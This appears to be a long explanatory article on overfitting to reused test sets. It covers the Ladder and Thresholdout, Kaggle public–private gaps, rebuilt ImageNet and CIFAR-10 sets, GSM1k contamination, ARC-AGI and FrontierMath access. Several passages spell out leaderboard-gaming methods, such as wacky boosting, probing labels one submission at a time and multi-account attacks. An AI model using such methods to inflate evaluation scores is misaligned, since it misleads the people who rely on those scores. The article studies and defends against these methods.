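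This procedure badly overstates accuracy, even though it looks sensible. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass both checks by luck. Each agrees with the labels only slightly more often than chance, but together they scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. On fresh data they scored 50%. When the analyst used Thresholdout for the same checks, the classifier essentially did not overfit to the holdout set. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

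The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. With the theorem's constants, 1,000 models and a tolerance of 10 points would require about 1.7 million holdout items for each overfitted model the budget allows. Thresholdout also works poorly with some models. A large neural network can memorise its training data and score nearly 100% on it, so almost every check would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate needn't come from the training set, so a developer could use a separate validation set.

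### Attacks on the Ladder, and repairs

The Ladder's guarantee is weakest for small test sets, which are common in medicine. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found an attack that exploits this. The attacker builds one simple model from each available measurement and submits them all. The Ladder hides most of their scores, but the last submission to change the published score must have done well on the public set. The attacker keeps that submission's measurement, submits models that pair it with each of the others, and again looks for the last one to change the score. Each round adds one measurement that fits the public data by chance.

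Ten rounds of this brought the published error down to about 0.4 on simulated data with 120 cases, split into training, public and final sets. The measurements had no real connection with the outcome, and predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 1.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues repaired the Ladder by adding noise to the published score. Their version, LadderBoot, samples the public set with replacement, drawing as many examples as the set contains, and scores the model on that sample. It does this b times and publishes the average. With b = 10, the noise is about a third of the ordinary standard error, which was enough to hide the jumps in the simulation. With b = 1,000, it is only about 3% of the standard error, and the attacker could still find the jumps.

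Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tested how many submissions an organiser could safely allow. They used brain-scan measurements from 628 people in an Alzheimer's disease challenge run by DREAM, a series of biomedical contests, and shuffled the outcomes so that any apparent success was overfitting. They set the tolerable overfitting at 0.05 on the same error scale. The Ladder at its usual strictness had exceeded this limit by the 794th submission, but LadderBoot was still within it at the 1,785th. DREAM challenges often allowed only three submissions, and the researchers suggest that a cautious organiser using LadderBoot could allow 300.

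Those figures depend on the data and on the attack. An attacker can also submit the same model many times and average out the noise, so the organiser has to reject repeats. A stricter Ladder would be safer, but teams may give up if their improvements rarely register.

A team that uses several accounts is a more serious problem than one that makes several submissions from a single account. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, showed that if one team controls M accounts, the upper bound on the Ladder's error grows to order (M log k / n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double it. If a team opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard with rounded scores, because it always publishes an account's first score. This is a realistic worry, since both PhysioNet and the Decathlon had teams with extra accounts.

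Zheng also found that the Ladder can be simplified to showing each team's best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η. The rounding is essential, because even if a leaderboard showed only exact ranks, a team with two accounts could work its way to a perfect score. The team would change one label at a time, submit from each account in turn, and keep every change that moved the lower-ranked account above the other.

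The version that sets its own step has a similar weakness. If a submission differs from the previous best on two items and gets both right, it gains two items, which is more than the standard error of the difference, 1.4. The leaderboard therefore publishes the improvement, and an attacker can correct the labels two at a time.

Zheng doubts that the fixed-step Ladder is worthwhile. A tighter count of the possible replies lowers the limit on the error for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items from 16 points to 12. Lowering it to 1 point still takes about a million test items if constants and logarithms are ignored, or about 15 million if they are included. An organiser with that much data might do better to give it to the teams for training. But this is a worst-case limit, and Zheng knew of no attack that reached it.

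Hardt (2017) described such an attack in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. Wacky boosting normally stalls against the Ladder because new random lists stop setting records. An attacker who is sure of some easy labels can avoid this by answering them wrongly at first and correcting a few at a time. Each submission then has a new chance of setting a record, and a record reveals how well the random part did. Hardt used this idea to prove that no leaderboard's error can shrink faster than n^(−1/3) if the scores it publishes are always close to the real ones.

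The solution is to publish less accurate scores. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the published score. Ignoring logarithms and constants, its error is of order n^(−0.4), or 2.5 points for 10,000 items, compared with 4.6 for the original Ladder. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n neutralised most of the attack. For a public set of 1,000 scans, that is 9.5 points, several times the gap between good teams, though Hardt considers it a small amount. Whether a better algorithm could reach the ideal rate of n^(−1/2) was left open.

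### Quotas, rounding and noise in real contests

Most organisers protect their leaderboards more simply, by capping the number of submissions. The formulas above suggest this is reasonable. The table gives the guaranteed limits, in percentage points, for a public set of 10,000 items at 95% confidence.

| What teams see | 10 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all the models are finished | 1.7 | 2.3 |
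| Every score, exact | 6.6 | 68 |
| Every score, rounded to whole points | 4.8 | 48 |
| The Ladder, with the best step and Zheng's count | 9.0 | 12 |

A quota of ten submissions with exact scores gives a better guarantee against overfitting than a thousand submissions to the Ladder. The Ladder's limit of 12 points is about the same as the limit for 30 submissions with exact scores. Rounding scores to whole points helps much less than a quota. It halves the bits in each score, which improves the guarantee only as much as halving the number of submissions would. The Ladder is useful when teams make hundreds of submissions, though real contests usually show far less overfitting than any of these limits allow.

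Recent DREAM challenges have differed widely in how many submissions they allowed. In the 2022 contest described in *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation*, teams predicted how strongly stretches of DNA switch on a gene. They could make up to 20 submissions a week during the second half of the 12-week contest. The leaderboard used only 13% of the test data, and the organisers kept the rest for the final ranking. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* describes a much tighter limit of five submissions in total.

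*Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* describes a contest that did use a descendant of the Ladder. Teams predicted how strongly drug-like compounds bind to kinases, a family of enzymes. In one round, the organisers ran a modified LadderBoot and limited teams to one submission a day for 60 days. They scored a later round on 394 compound–kinase pairs.

The leukaemia contest in *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis* had only 100 test patients, too few to split. Its organisers accepted one submission a week for 12 weeks, scoring each week on a different random subset of about 75% of the patients. For a score that is an average over patients, this adds noise a little over half the size of the ordinary standard error, about as much as LadderBoot with b = 3. The organisers had good reason to add noise to the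 weekly scores, because they used the same 100 patients for the final ranking.

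## What fresh test data show about past overfitting

In the theoretical worst case, a thousand submissions can make a leaderboard almost meaningless. Researchers have measured how much overfitting has occurred in practice by scoring existing models on fresh data that nobody had tuned to. Tuning to the test set usually explains little of the difference in scores between the original and fresh test data, but some small contests and several families of language models are exceptions.

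### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle usually draws its public and private test items from a single shuffled pool, so the difference between a submission's two scores estimates the items gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) used this difference to study 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

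Among the contests scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions (35,247) was on predicting votes. It had about 249,000 public items and as many private ones, and the public and private scores stayed close together throughout. On a yes-or-no test of that size, wacky boosting with 35,000 random lists would have added almost 9 points to the public score, while picking the luckiest of 35,000 equally good models would have added only about 0.4. The closeness of the scores therefore rules out anything like a successful attack, but not a small gain from selecting lucky models.

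Many submissions are first attempts, so an average over all of them could hide overfitting among the best ones. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the 10% of submissions with the best public scores in the four largest accuracy contests. In two contests, public and private scores matched closely. In a speech-recognition contest, the private scores were about a point higher. In an insurance contest, where accuracies were around 55%, the public scores were about a point higher. With nearly 200,000 test items, a gap of one point is about four standard errors, so it probably isn't chance, but it is too small to mislead people much about how good the models were.

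The study's most sensitive test calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, the pattern adaptive reuse would produce. However, the test exaggerates the evidence because it treats submissions as independent, even though many teams use the same software. The leading teams most likely did overfit to the public items, usually by less than a point.

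Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results any more reliable. Their data can't answer that question because they come from Kaggle, where teams know that the private score decides the prizes. This gives teams a strong reason, absent on benchmarks with no private part, not to trust a lucky public score.

### Small test sets and a perfect score

In 29 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was within about 2 points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive. The other five had larger gaps. In one, on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers confirmed that they had not split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The remaining three had a public set of 90 items or private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues don't count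 any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items.

A contest on throat cancer shows how badly a small public set can mislead. The MD Anderson Cancer Center ran it in 2016 on Kaggle's platform for teaching (Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues, 2018, *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*). The nine entrants had to predict whether a tumour was positive for HPV, a virus that causes many such cancers. They could use patients' clinical records and **radiomics**, numerical features that software extracts from medical scans. The metric was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random HPV-positive patient above a random HPV-negative one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

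The team that led on the public set with an AUC of 1.0 scored 0.52 on the private set and finished last. The winner, a team of biostatisticians, scored 0.92 on the private set and had also done well on the public one.

The organisers had 315 patients and kept 165 for testing, so each half of the test set had about 82. Only 14.9% of patients overall were HPV-negative, which leaves about 12 in each half. With so few, the AUC of a useless model has a standard deviation of 0.09. A team that tried a hundred such models could expect the best to score about 0.73, high enough to look like a real result.

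Picking a lucky model would still not produce a perfect score. Elhalawani and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, and the small number of patients would have made systematic overfitting easy. A contestant could give one patient a score of 1 and everyone else 0. The AUC would then be 0.507 if that patient is HPV-positive, 0.458 if the patient is HPV-negative, and exactly 0.5 if the patient isn't in the public half. One submission can therefore reveal one label. A contestant can also learn labels more gradually by keeping changes that raise the score. The limit of two submissions a day would have slowed both methods but not prevented them.

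The private set was just as small, so its scores may be unreliable too. In a companion contest to predict tumour recurrence, the winner also had a private AUC of 0.92. But only 7.6% of the patients had a recurrence, or about six in the private half, and each of those six could change the AUC by up to 0.17.

A hidden set can also be too small to show whether anyone has overfitted. On the document leaderboard of MS MARCO, a set of search-engine tests from Microsoft, systems rank web pages for 5,793 public queries. Every submission also covers 45 hidden queries, which don't count towards the public score. In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) redrew the public queries at random 1,000 times, and the top system stayed first in 91% of the trials. Redrawing the same queries can't reveal overfitting to them, however. On the 45 hidden queries, the system's expected rank was between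 third and sixth, depending on the metric and who judged the results.

Craswell and colleagues doubt that the top system had overfitted, because its institution had made only two submissions, while others had made up to 12. With 45 queries, the lower rank could easily be noise. But they think a group could still overfit with few submissions, because research groups copy whatever has worked on the leaderboard, and a newcomer's first entry may already contain years of other people's tuning to the same queries.

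### Kaggle up to 2025

More recent Kaggle data look similar, although the measure is slightly different. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) covers competitions up to June 2025. For each one, it divides the average difference between participants' public and private scores, ignoring its sign, by the range of the public scores. The result is typically 5–10%, or 2 to 4 points if public scores run from 50 to 90.

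This figure suggests that large gaps have remained unusual, but it is not an estimate of overfitting. A private score 3 points higher than the public one counts as much as one 3 points lower, so noise alone produces a positive average. One terrible submission also widens the range, which makes the percentage smaller.

The exceptions are more informative. A 2021 contest on predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours had only about 310 samples, and its scores were almost indistinguishable from guessing. In the Optiver contest on stock prices, teams cut their public error to nearly zero but improved very little on the private scores, which came from real market data that arrived after the deadline.

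In the M5 contest, teams forecast Walmart's daily sales for 28 days. Many of the leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a constant between 1.02 and 1.05, which improved their public scores. They expected sales to rise in June, as in earlier years, but the trend broke in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others that had avoided the multiplier rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. A multiplier tuned on one month has had only one test, no matter how many products the forecast covers. The brain recordings from seven people have the same weakness, because they contain far fewer independent observations than items.

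### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Many research benchmarks keep no test data private, so someone has to build fresh data to check for overfitting. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. By 2019 developers had been tuning models to both for about a decade. The researchers took new pictures from the original sources, limited the ImageNet photographs to a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions. This produced 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

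Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, chance would rarely cause a difference of more than one point. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and straight lines fit the results well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

These slopes are the main argument against adaptive reuse as the cause. Later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. If their progress had been partly overfitting, each extra point on the old test would have come with a gain of less than one point on the new test, but the gain was more than one point.

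Recht and colleagues suggest that the new images were simply a little harder. They illustrate this with a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentage (0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%). Raising the average difficulty μ moves every classifier down the curve by the same distance and keeps them in order. The last column of the table applies this conversion to some of their results.

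| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network on the old set | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, a single shift in difficulty accounts for both a drop of 3 points and a drop of 12. The steep slope of 1.69 therefore seems to come mostly from the 100% ceiling on accuracy, and it isn't good evidence that newer models do better on new images. The argument against adaptive reuse as the cause of the drops still holds, because growing overfitting would have moved the newest models further down the curve than the old ones.

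Recht and colleagues admit they can't exclude the possibility that overfitting might have shifted every model by about the same amount, which would also produce a uniform shift. The random-features result makes this less likely. The researchers wrote the random-features program themselves, so it had not been through years of public competition on CIFAR-10, but it moved as far down the curve as the best network.

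Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set to test whether careful copying could produce harder images. They had shown each candidate photograph to at least ten online workers and recorded how many agreed that it belonged to its class. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set when they chose the photographs with the most agreement, 3 points lower when they used a threshold of 70% agreement, and 12 points lower when they matched the agreement levels of the original images. All three sets had correct labels, yet the choice between them affected scores more than the choice between almost any two networks since AlexNet.

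This shows that image selection can cause a drop of that size, but not that it did. Judged by the workers' votes, the matched set was slightly easier than the original (73% average agreement against 71%), yet models did much worse on it. Noise in the votes may be part of the reason. A photograph that only 60% of people would accept has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten, so if the pool contained many doubtful photographs, some would have entered the new set by chance. A small experiment on CIFAR-10 suggested that people found the new images no harder than the original ones.

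Later work supports the finding that models keep their ranking on new data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. The main ImageNet-era designs, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's ranking is more useful than its accuracy figures, which often fail to carry over even to similar data.

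### GSM1k and school arithmetic

Language models are harder to check, because their training data may include the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, commissioned GSM1k, a private counterpart to the GSM8K set of school maths problems (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. The researchers kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, after having a second person solve each one independently and matching the size of the numerical answers to GSM8K's.

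They checked in three ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. These checks are better evidence of equal difficulty than Recht and colleagues had for their images.

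The drops differed by family:

| Models | Change from GSM8K to GSM1k |
|---|---|
| Phi and Mistral | Lower for almost every size and version; Phi-2 lost 6 points |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama | The same pattern, but weaker |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral Large | Little or none; some Claude models did slightly better |

The largest drop of any model was 8 points. With about 1,200 problems in each set, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of almost 2 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points in one model could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain a drop in nearly every member of a model family. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on the new problems.

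Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they measured the average log-probability per character that each model gave to GSM8K's test problems. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract calls this figure the squared correlation, while the analysis gives it as the correlation itself.)

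Individual models show why the link is weak. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, but it hardly overfitted. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect it learned about GSM8K's solutions through this grader. They also suggest that some developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

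Overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size. The leading models may have avoided contamination, or they may have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

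GSM1k measures only the items gap. The 19-point lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to practice on maths problems would appear equally on GSM8K and GSM1k, so comparing scores on the two sets would not reveal it.

All these results are for models available by July 2024. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k once three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it and can't easily be tested with it. For a 2026 model, the closest parallel is Ellamind's test of Soofi S on held-back data, though that was not an outside check.

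Hardt thinks the reassuring findings about ImageNet may not extend to language models. The models competing on ImageNet all trained on the same images, but language models may differ widely in how much their training prepared them for a test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

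### Why overfitting has usually been mild

The simplest explanation is that chance has little effect on scores when the test set is large. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 75.6% has a standard error of only 0.19 points. Among a thousand equally good models whose scores varied independently, the best would score about 0.6 points too high.

Similarity between models reduces this effect further. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. At that level of agreement, the best of a thousand models would score about 0.4 points too high instead of 0.6. By the standard method, developers could test about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, with a guarantee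 that every score would be within one point of its expected value. Mania and colleagues calculate that taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. They also found high similarity among models from automated searches through many settings, which matters because such searches produce far more models than people do.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* argues that having many classes may also help. On 50,000 yes-or-no questions, the score of a random list of answers has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. With a thousand possible answers per question, it is 0.014 points, so an attacker who combines random lists has much less chance variation to exploit. The benefit is probably smaller for real developers, because even when a good model can't classify a photograph confidently, it usually narrows the answer to a few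 classes. Many classes can't be the whole explanation either, because Mania and colleagues report that a rebuilt test set for MNIST, which has only ten classes of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting. The forty Kaggle contests scored by AUC, normally a metric for two classes, also looked much like the rest, although Roelofs and colleagues lacked the data to put error bars on those scores.

Developers' habits may also matter. Recht and colleagues mention Blum and Hardt's idea that researchers unknowingly follow something like the Ladder. They also raise the possibility that ordinary training methods produce only a narrow range of models, few of which would fit the test set by accident. Their experiments give little reason to prefer either explanation.

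Finally, competitors can check their models on their own data. In cross-validation, a team divides its training data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part it left out, and repeats this for each part. A change that raises the public score but not the cross-validation score looks suspicious. In M5, models that relied on cross-validation held up better than those with multipliers. This evidence is circumstantial, since careful teams may differ from others in many ways. Bönisch and Losaria found that cross-validation and the two leaderboards belonged to the most common topic in the forums of Kaggle's larger prize contests.

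Cross-validation also needs enough training data to be reliable. Entrants in the HPV contest had 150 patients to train on, about 22 of them HPV-negative. Even if a team had tested on all 150 in turn, the AUC of a model no better than chance would have had a standard deviation of about 0.07, only slightly below the 0.09 on the public leaderboard.

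## What a hidden control set cannot detect

A hidden control set can reveal overfitting to the public items, but not overfitting to the metric. Hidden sets also become less reliable with repeated use, and outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them.

### Flaws that both sets share

In the tumour contest, suppose half of the scans show tumours, and the scanner mark appears on 80% of the tumour scans and 10% of the healthy ones. One entry classifies scans by the mark alone, so it gets 80% of the tumour scans and 90% of the healthy ones right, or 85% overall. Another entry classifies them by the lungs and is right 83% of the time, wherever the scans come from.

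| Expected accuracy (invented numbers) | Looks for the mark | Examines the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Public set | 85% | 83% |
| Hidden control set | 85% | 83% |
| New hospital, no marks | 50% | 83% |

Neither entry should do worse on the hidden set than on the public one, so the organiser finds no overfitting and probably gives the prize to the model that detects the mark. At the new hospital, that model classifies every patient as healthy, including those with tumours.

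Collecting more hidden scans of the same kind makes the wrong model more likely to win. If the two models' errors are independent, the wrong model wins about 96% of the time on 2,000 hidden scans and more than 99.9% of the time on 8,000.

Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so in theory nobody can prepare for them. The ARC Prize, a yearly contest, ranks entries on private puzzles so that memorising the public ones doesn't help.

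In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that models now overfit even when the test puzzles are kept private. If the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on both. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

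That is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles. It doesn't show how many points that training added, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect. The organisers publish the public puzzles for practice, so training on them isn't cheating. But ARC-AGI is supposed to measure how well a system copes with the unfamiliar, so knowing the format undermines the result more than it would in a maths exam.

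### How ARC-AGI's private set wore out

For years the ARC organisers used the same 100 private puzzles for the running leaderboard and the final ranking. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimate in *ARC Prize 2024* that participants in four contests had received about 10,000 scores on these puzzles, which had not changed since 2019.

Nobody has measured how much this inflated the results. A score near 50% on 100 puzzles has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the luckiest of 10,000 equally good and unrelated programs would score about 19 points too high. The real inflation must be much lower, because most entries were far weaker than the best ones and many were variants of each other. Wacky boosting wouldn't have worked, because a random grid is almost never correct.

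The private set had another fault, which keeping the puzzles secret did not fix: many of them could be solved by brute-force search through simple programs. The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the puzzles, but the year's entries together solved 49%, all by some form of this search. Chollet and colleagues conclude that much of the set is of little use for measuring general intelligence.

The set was also too small to rank programs with similar scores. In 2024 the second and third prizes went to programs that scored 40%, and the fourth and fifth to programs that scored 37%. If two programs disagree on 20 of the 100 puzzles, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a three-point gap is weak evidence that one program is better. In 2025, with 120 private puzzles, the fourth and fifth place programs scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a difference of less than a fifth of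 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, uses 120 "semi-private" puzzles to score entries during the contest and another 120 for the final ranking. This split stops teams from tuning to the final puzzles while the contest is running, but it doesn't help if the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on March 25, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. At launch, humans could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored 0.26%.

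The new format did not stay difficult for long. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games under the standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% under a set-up that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. The games were equally secret in both set-ups, but the scores differed by 37 points. A hidden set cannot show which testing conditions are right, and the organisers now publish both figures.

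### Questions that pass through a company's servers

The middle set is only semi-private because the organisers have to send its tasks to the companies whose models they test. A company that stored the tasks could have people or a stronger model solve them, then train on the tasks and answers.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the contest, protects the data mainly by requiring companies to agree not to retain it and by releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also keeps web search off during tests, because a search query could leak a task onto the web. Sculley and colleagues point out that agreements like these still require trust. The company must not change its policy later, and every researcher who handles the data must follow the rules without a mistake.

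The nonprofit also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the public tasks are easier or more exposed, models should do better on them, so a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. It could also mean that models have improved, since a model that scores 99.9% on one set has almost no room to do better on the other.

A large gap is ambiguous too. In 2024 the organisers treated a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting to the public puzzles. One of the seven listed entries scored 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private one. The other six averaged a gap of about 4 points, so this entry's gap was about 12 points larger, or roughly two standard errors. That looks suspicious, but with seven entries it could be luck. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* acknowledges that the public set seemed easier for reasons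 the organisers couldn't identify, and lists small samples, uncalibrated difficulty, contamination and overfitting as possible causes.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers matched the difficulty of the two sets more closely and now accept a new high score only if the two results are within 3 points. This limit is strict for sets of this size. If the puzzles were chosen at random, a score near 50% on 120 of them would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and an honest entry would break the rule more than half the time. Matching the sets reduces this noise but probably doesn't remove it.

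### FrontierMath and the sponsor's access

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI paid for it and got access to most of the problems, and no other developer has that access. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes who could see which problems at that time.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | OpenAI could see | Epoch AI held out |
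|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | All the problems and 237 solutions | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 48 | 28 problems and their solutions | 20 problems and their solutions |

The holdout for Tiers 1–3 is weaker than it may sound, because OpenAI had the questions and could have had mathematicians solve them. OpenAI had neither the questions nor the solutions for the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4.

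If OpenAI's models benefited from this access, they should do worse on the held-out problems. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems and 52% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of those OpenAI could see. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of them were held out, compared with about three if the model had solved both groups at the same rate.

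These results are reassuring about Tier 4, but the comparison isn't very sensitive. In Tiers 1–3, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a 10-point advantage could easily go unnoticed. The held-out problems are also of the same kind as the others. If OpenAI had used its access to learn what kinds of problems Epoch AI tends to set, its models would have improved on both parts, and comparing the scores would not reveal the advantage.

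A holdout also doesn't determine who runs the test. OpenAI has published FrontierMath scores from its own runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says Epoch AI had no part in them. It suggests that OpenAI's results for o3 and o3-mini may have differed from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used a better set-up, more computing power or a different subset of 180 problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's later launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. Readers couldn't run the test themselves to check which figure was right, because they don't have the problems.

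Secrecy probably also made mistakes in the problems harder to find. In June 2026, after FrontierMath had been in use for more than a year, Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The set now has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of them are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. Tier 4 may not be useful for much longer, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on it.

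A sponsor can't get early access to the answers for Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, because nobody had solved any of its 68 problems as of August 2026. But the benchmark is public, and Epoch AI expects solutions to end up in training data once people publish them.

### Private benchmarks and saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for **saturation**, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, which seems to suggest that hiding a test has little effect.

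Their index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test with n questions, they calculate

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²).

R is the gap in score between the first and fifth models, divided by the noise. The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

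The formula for SE divides by √n where the usual one divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate the results, but it makes small gaps between scores look like noise. On a test with 400 questions, scores of 90% and 86% give an index of 0.86, which counts as high, while the usual formula would give 0.05, which counts as low. When they tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula.

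A more basic weakness of the comparison between public and private benchmarks is that only four of the 60 were private. If secrecy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of four randomly chosen benchmarks would be highly saturated, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. The study also can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

Akhtar and colleagues name age and test size as the most consistent factors in their statistical model of benchmark saturation. The raw effect of age was small and not statistically significant, with 43% of the newest benchmarks saturated and 55% of the oldest. The link with size is partly built into the index, which gives the same gap more weight when the test is larger.

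Saturation is different from overfitting. If five models really can solve 99% of school maths problems, a test of those problems is saturated even though nobody has overfitted to it. If one developer trains on leaked questions and pulls ahead of the rest, the benchmark looks less saturated. Hiding the questions helps prevent leaks, but it can't stop a benchmark from saturating as models get better at the task.

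Akhtar and colleagues recognise that saturation can be a sign of real progress. They advise refreshing the questions regularly, for example by rotating hidden subsets, rather than relying on secrecy alone. This advice is sensible, but ARC-AGI's 10,000 scores support it better than the comparison with four private benchmarks does.

### Private content and public design

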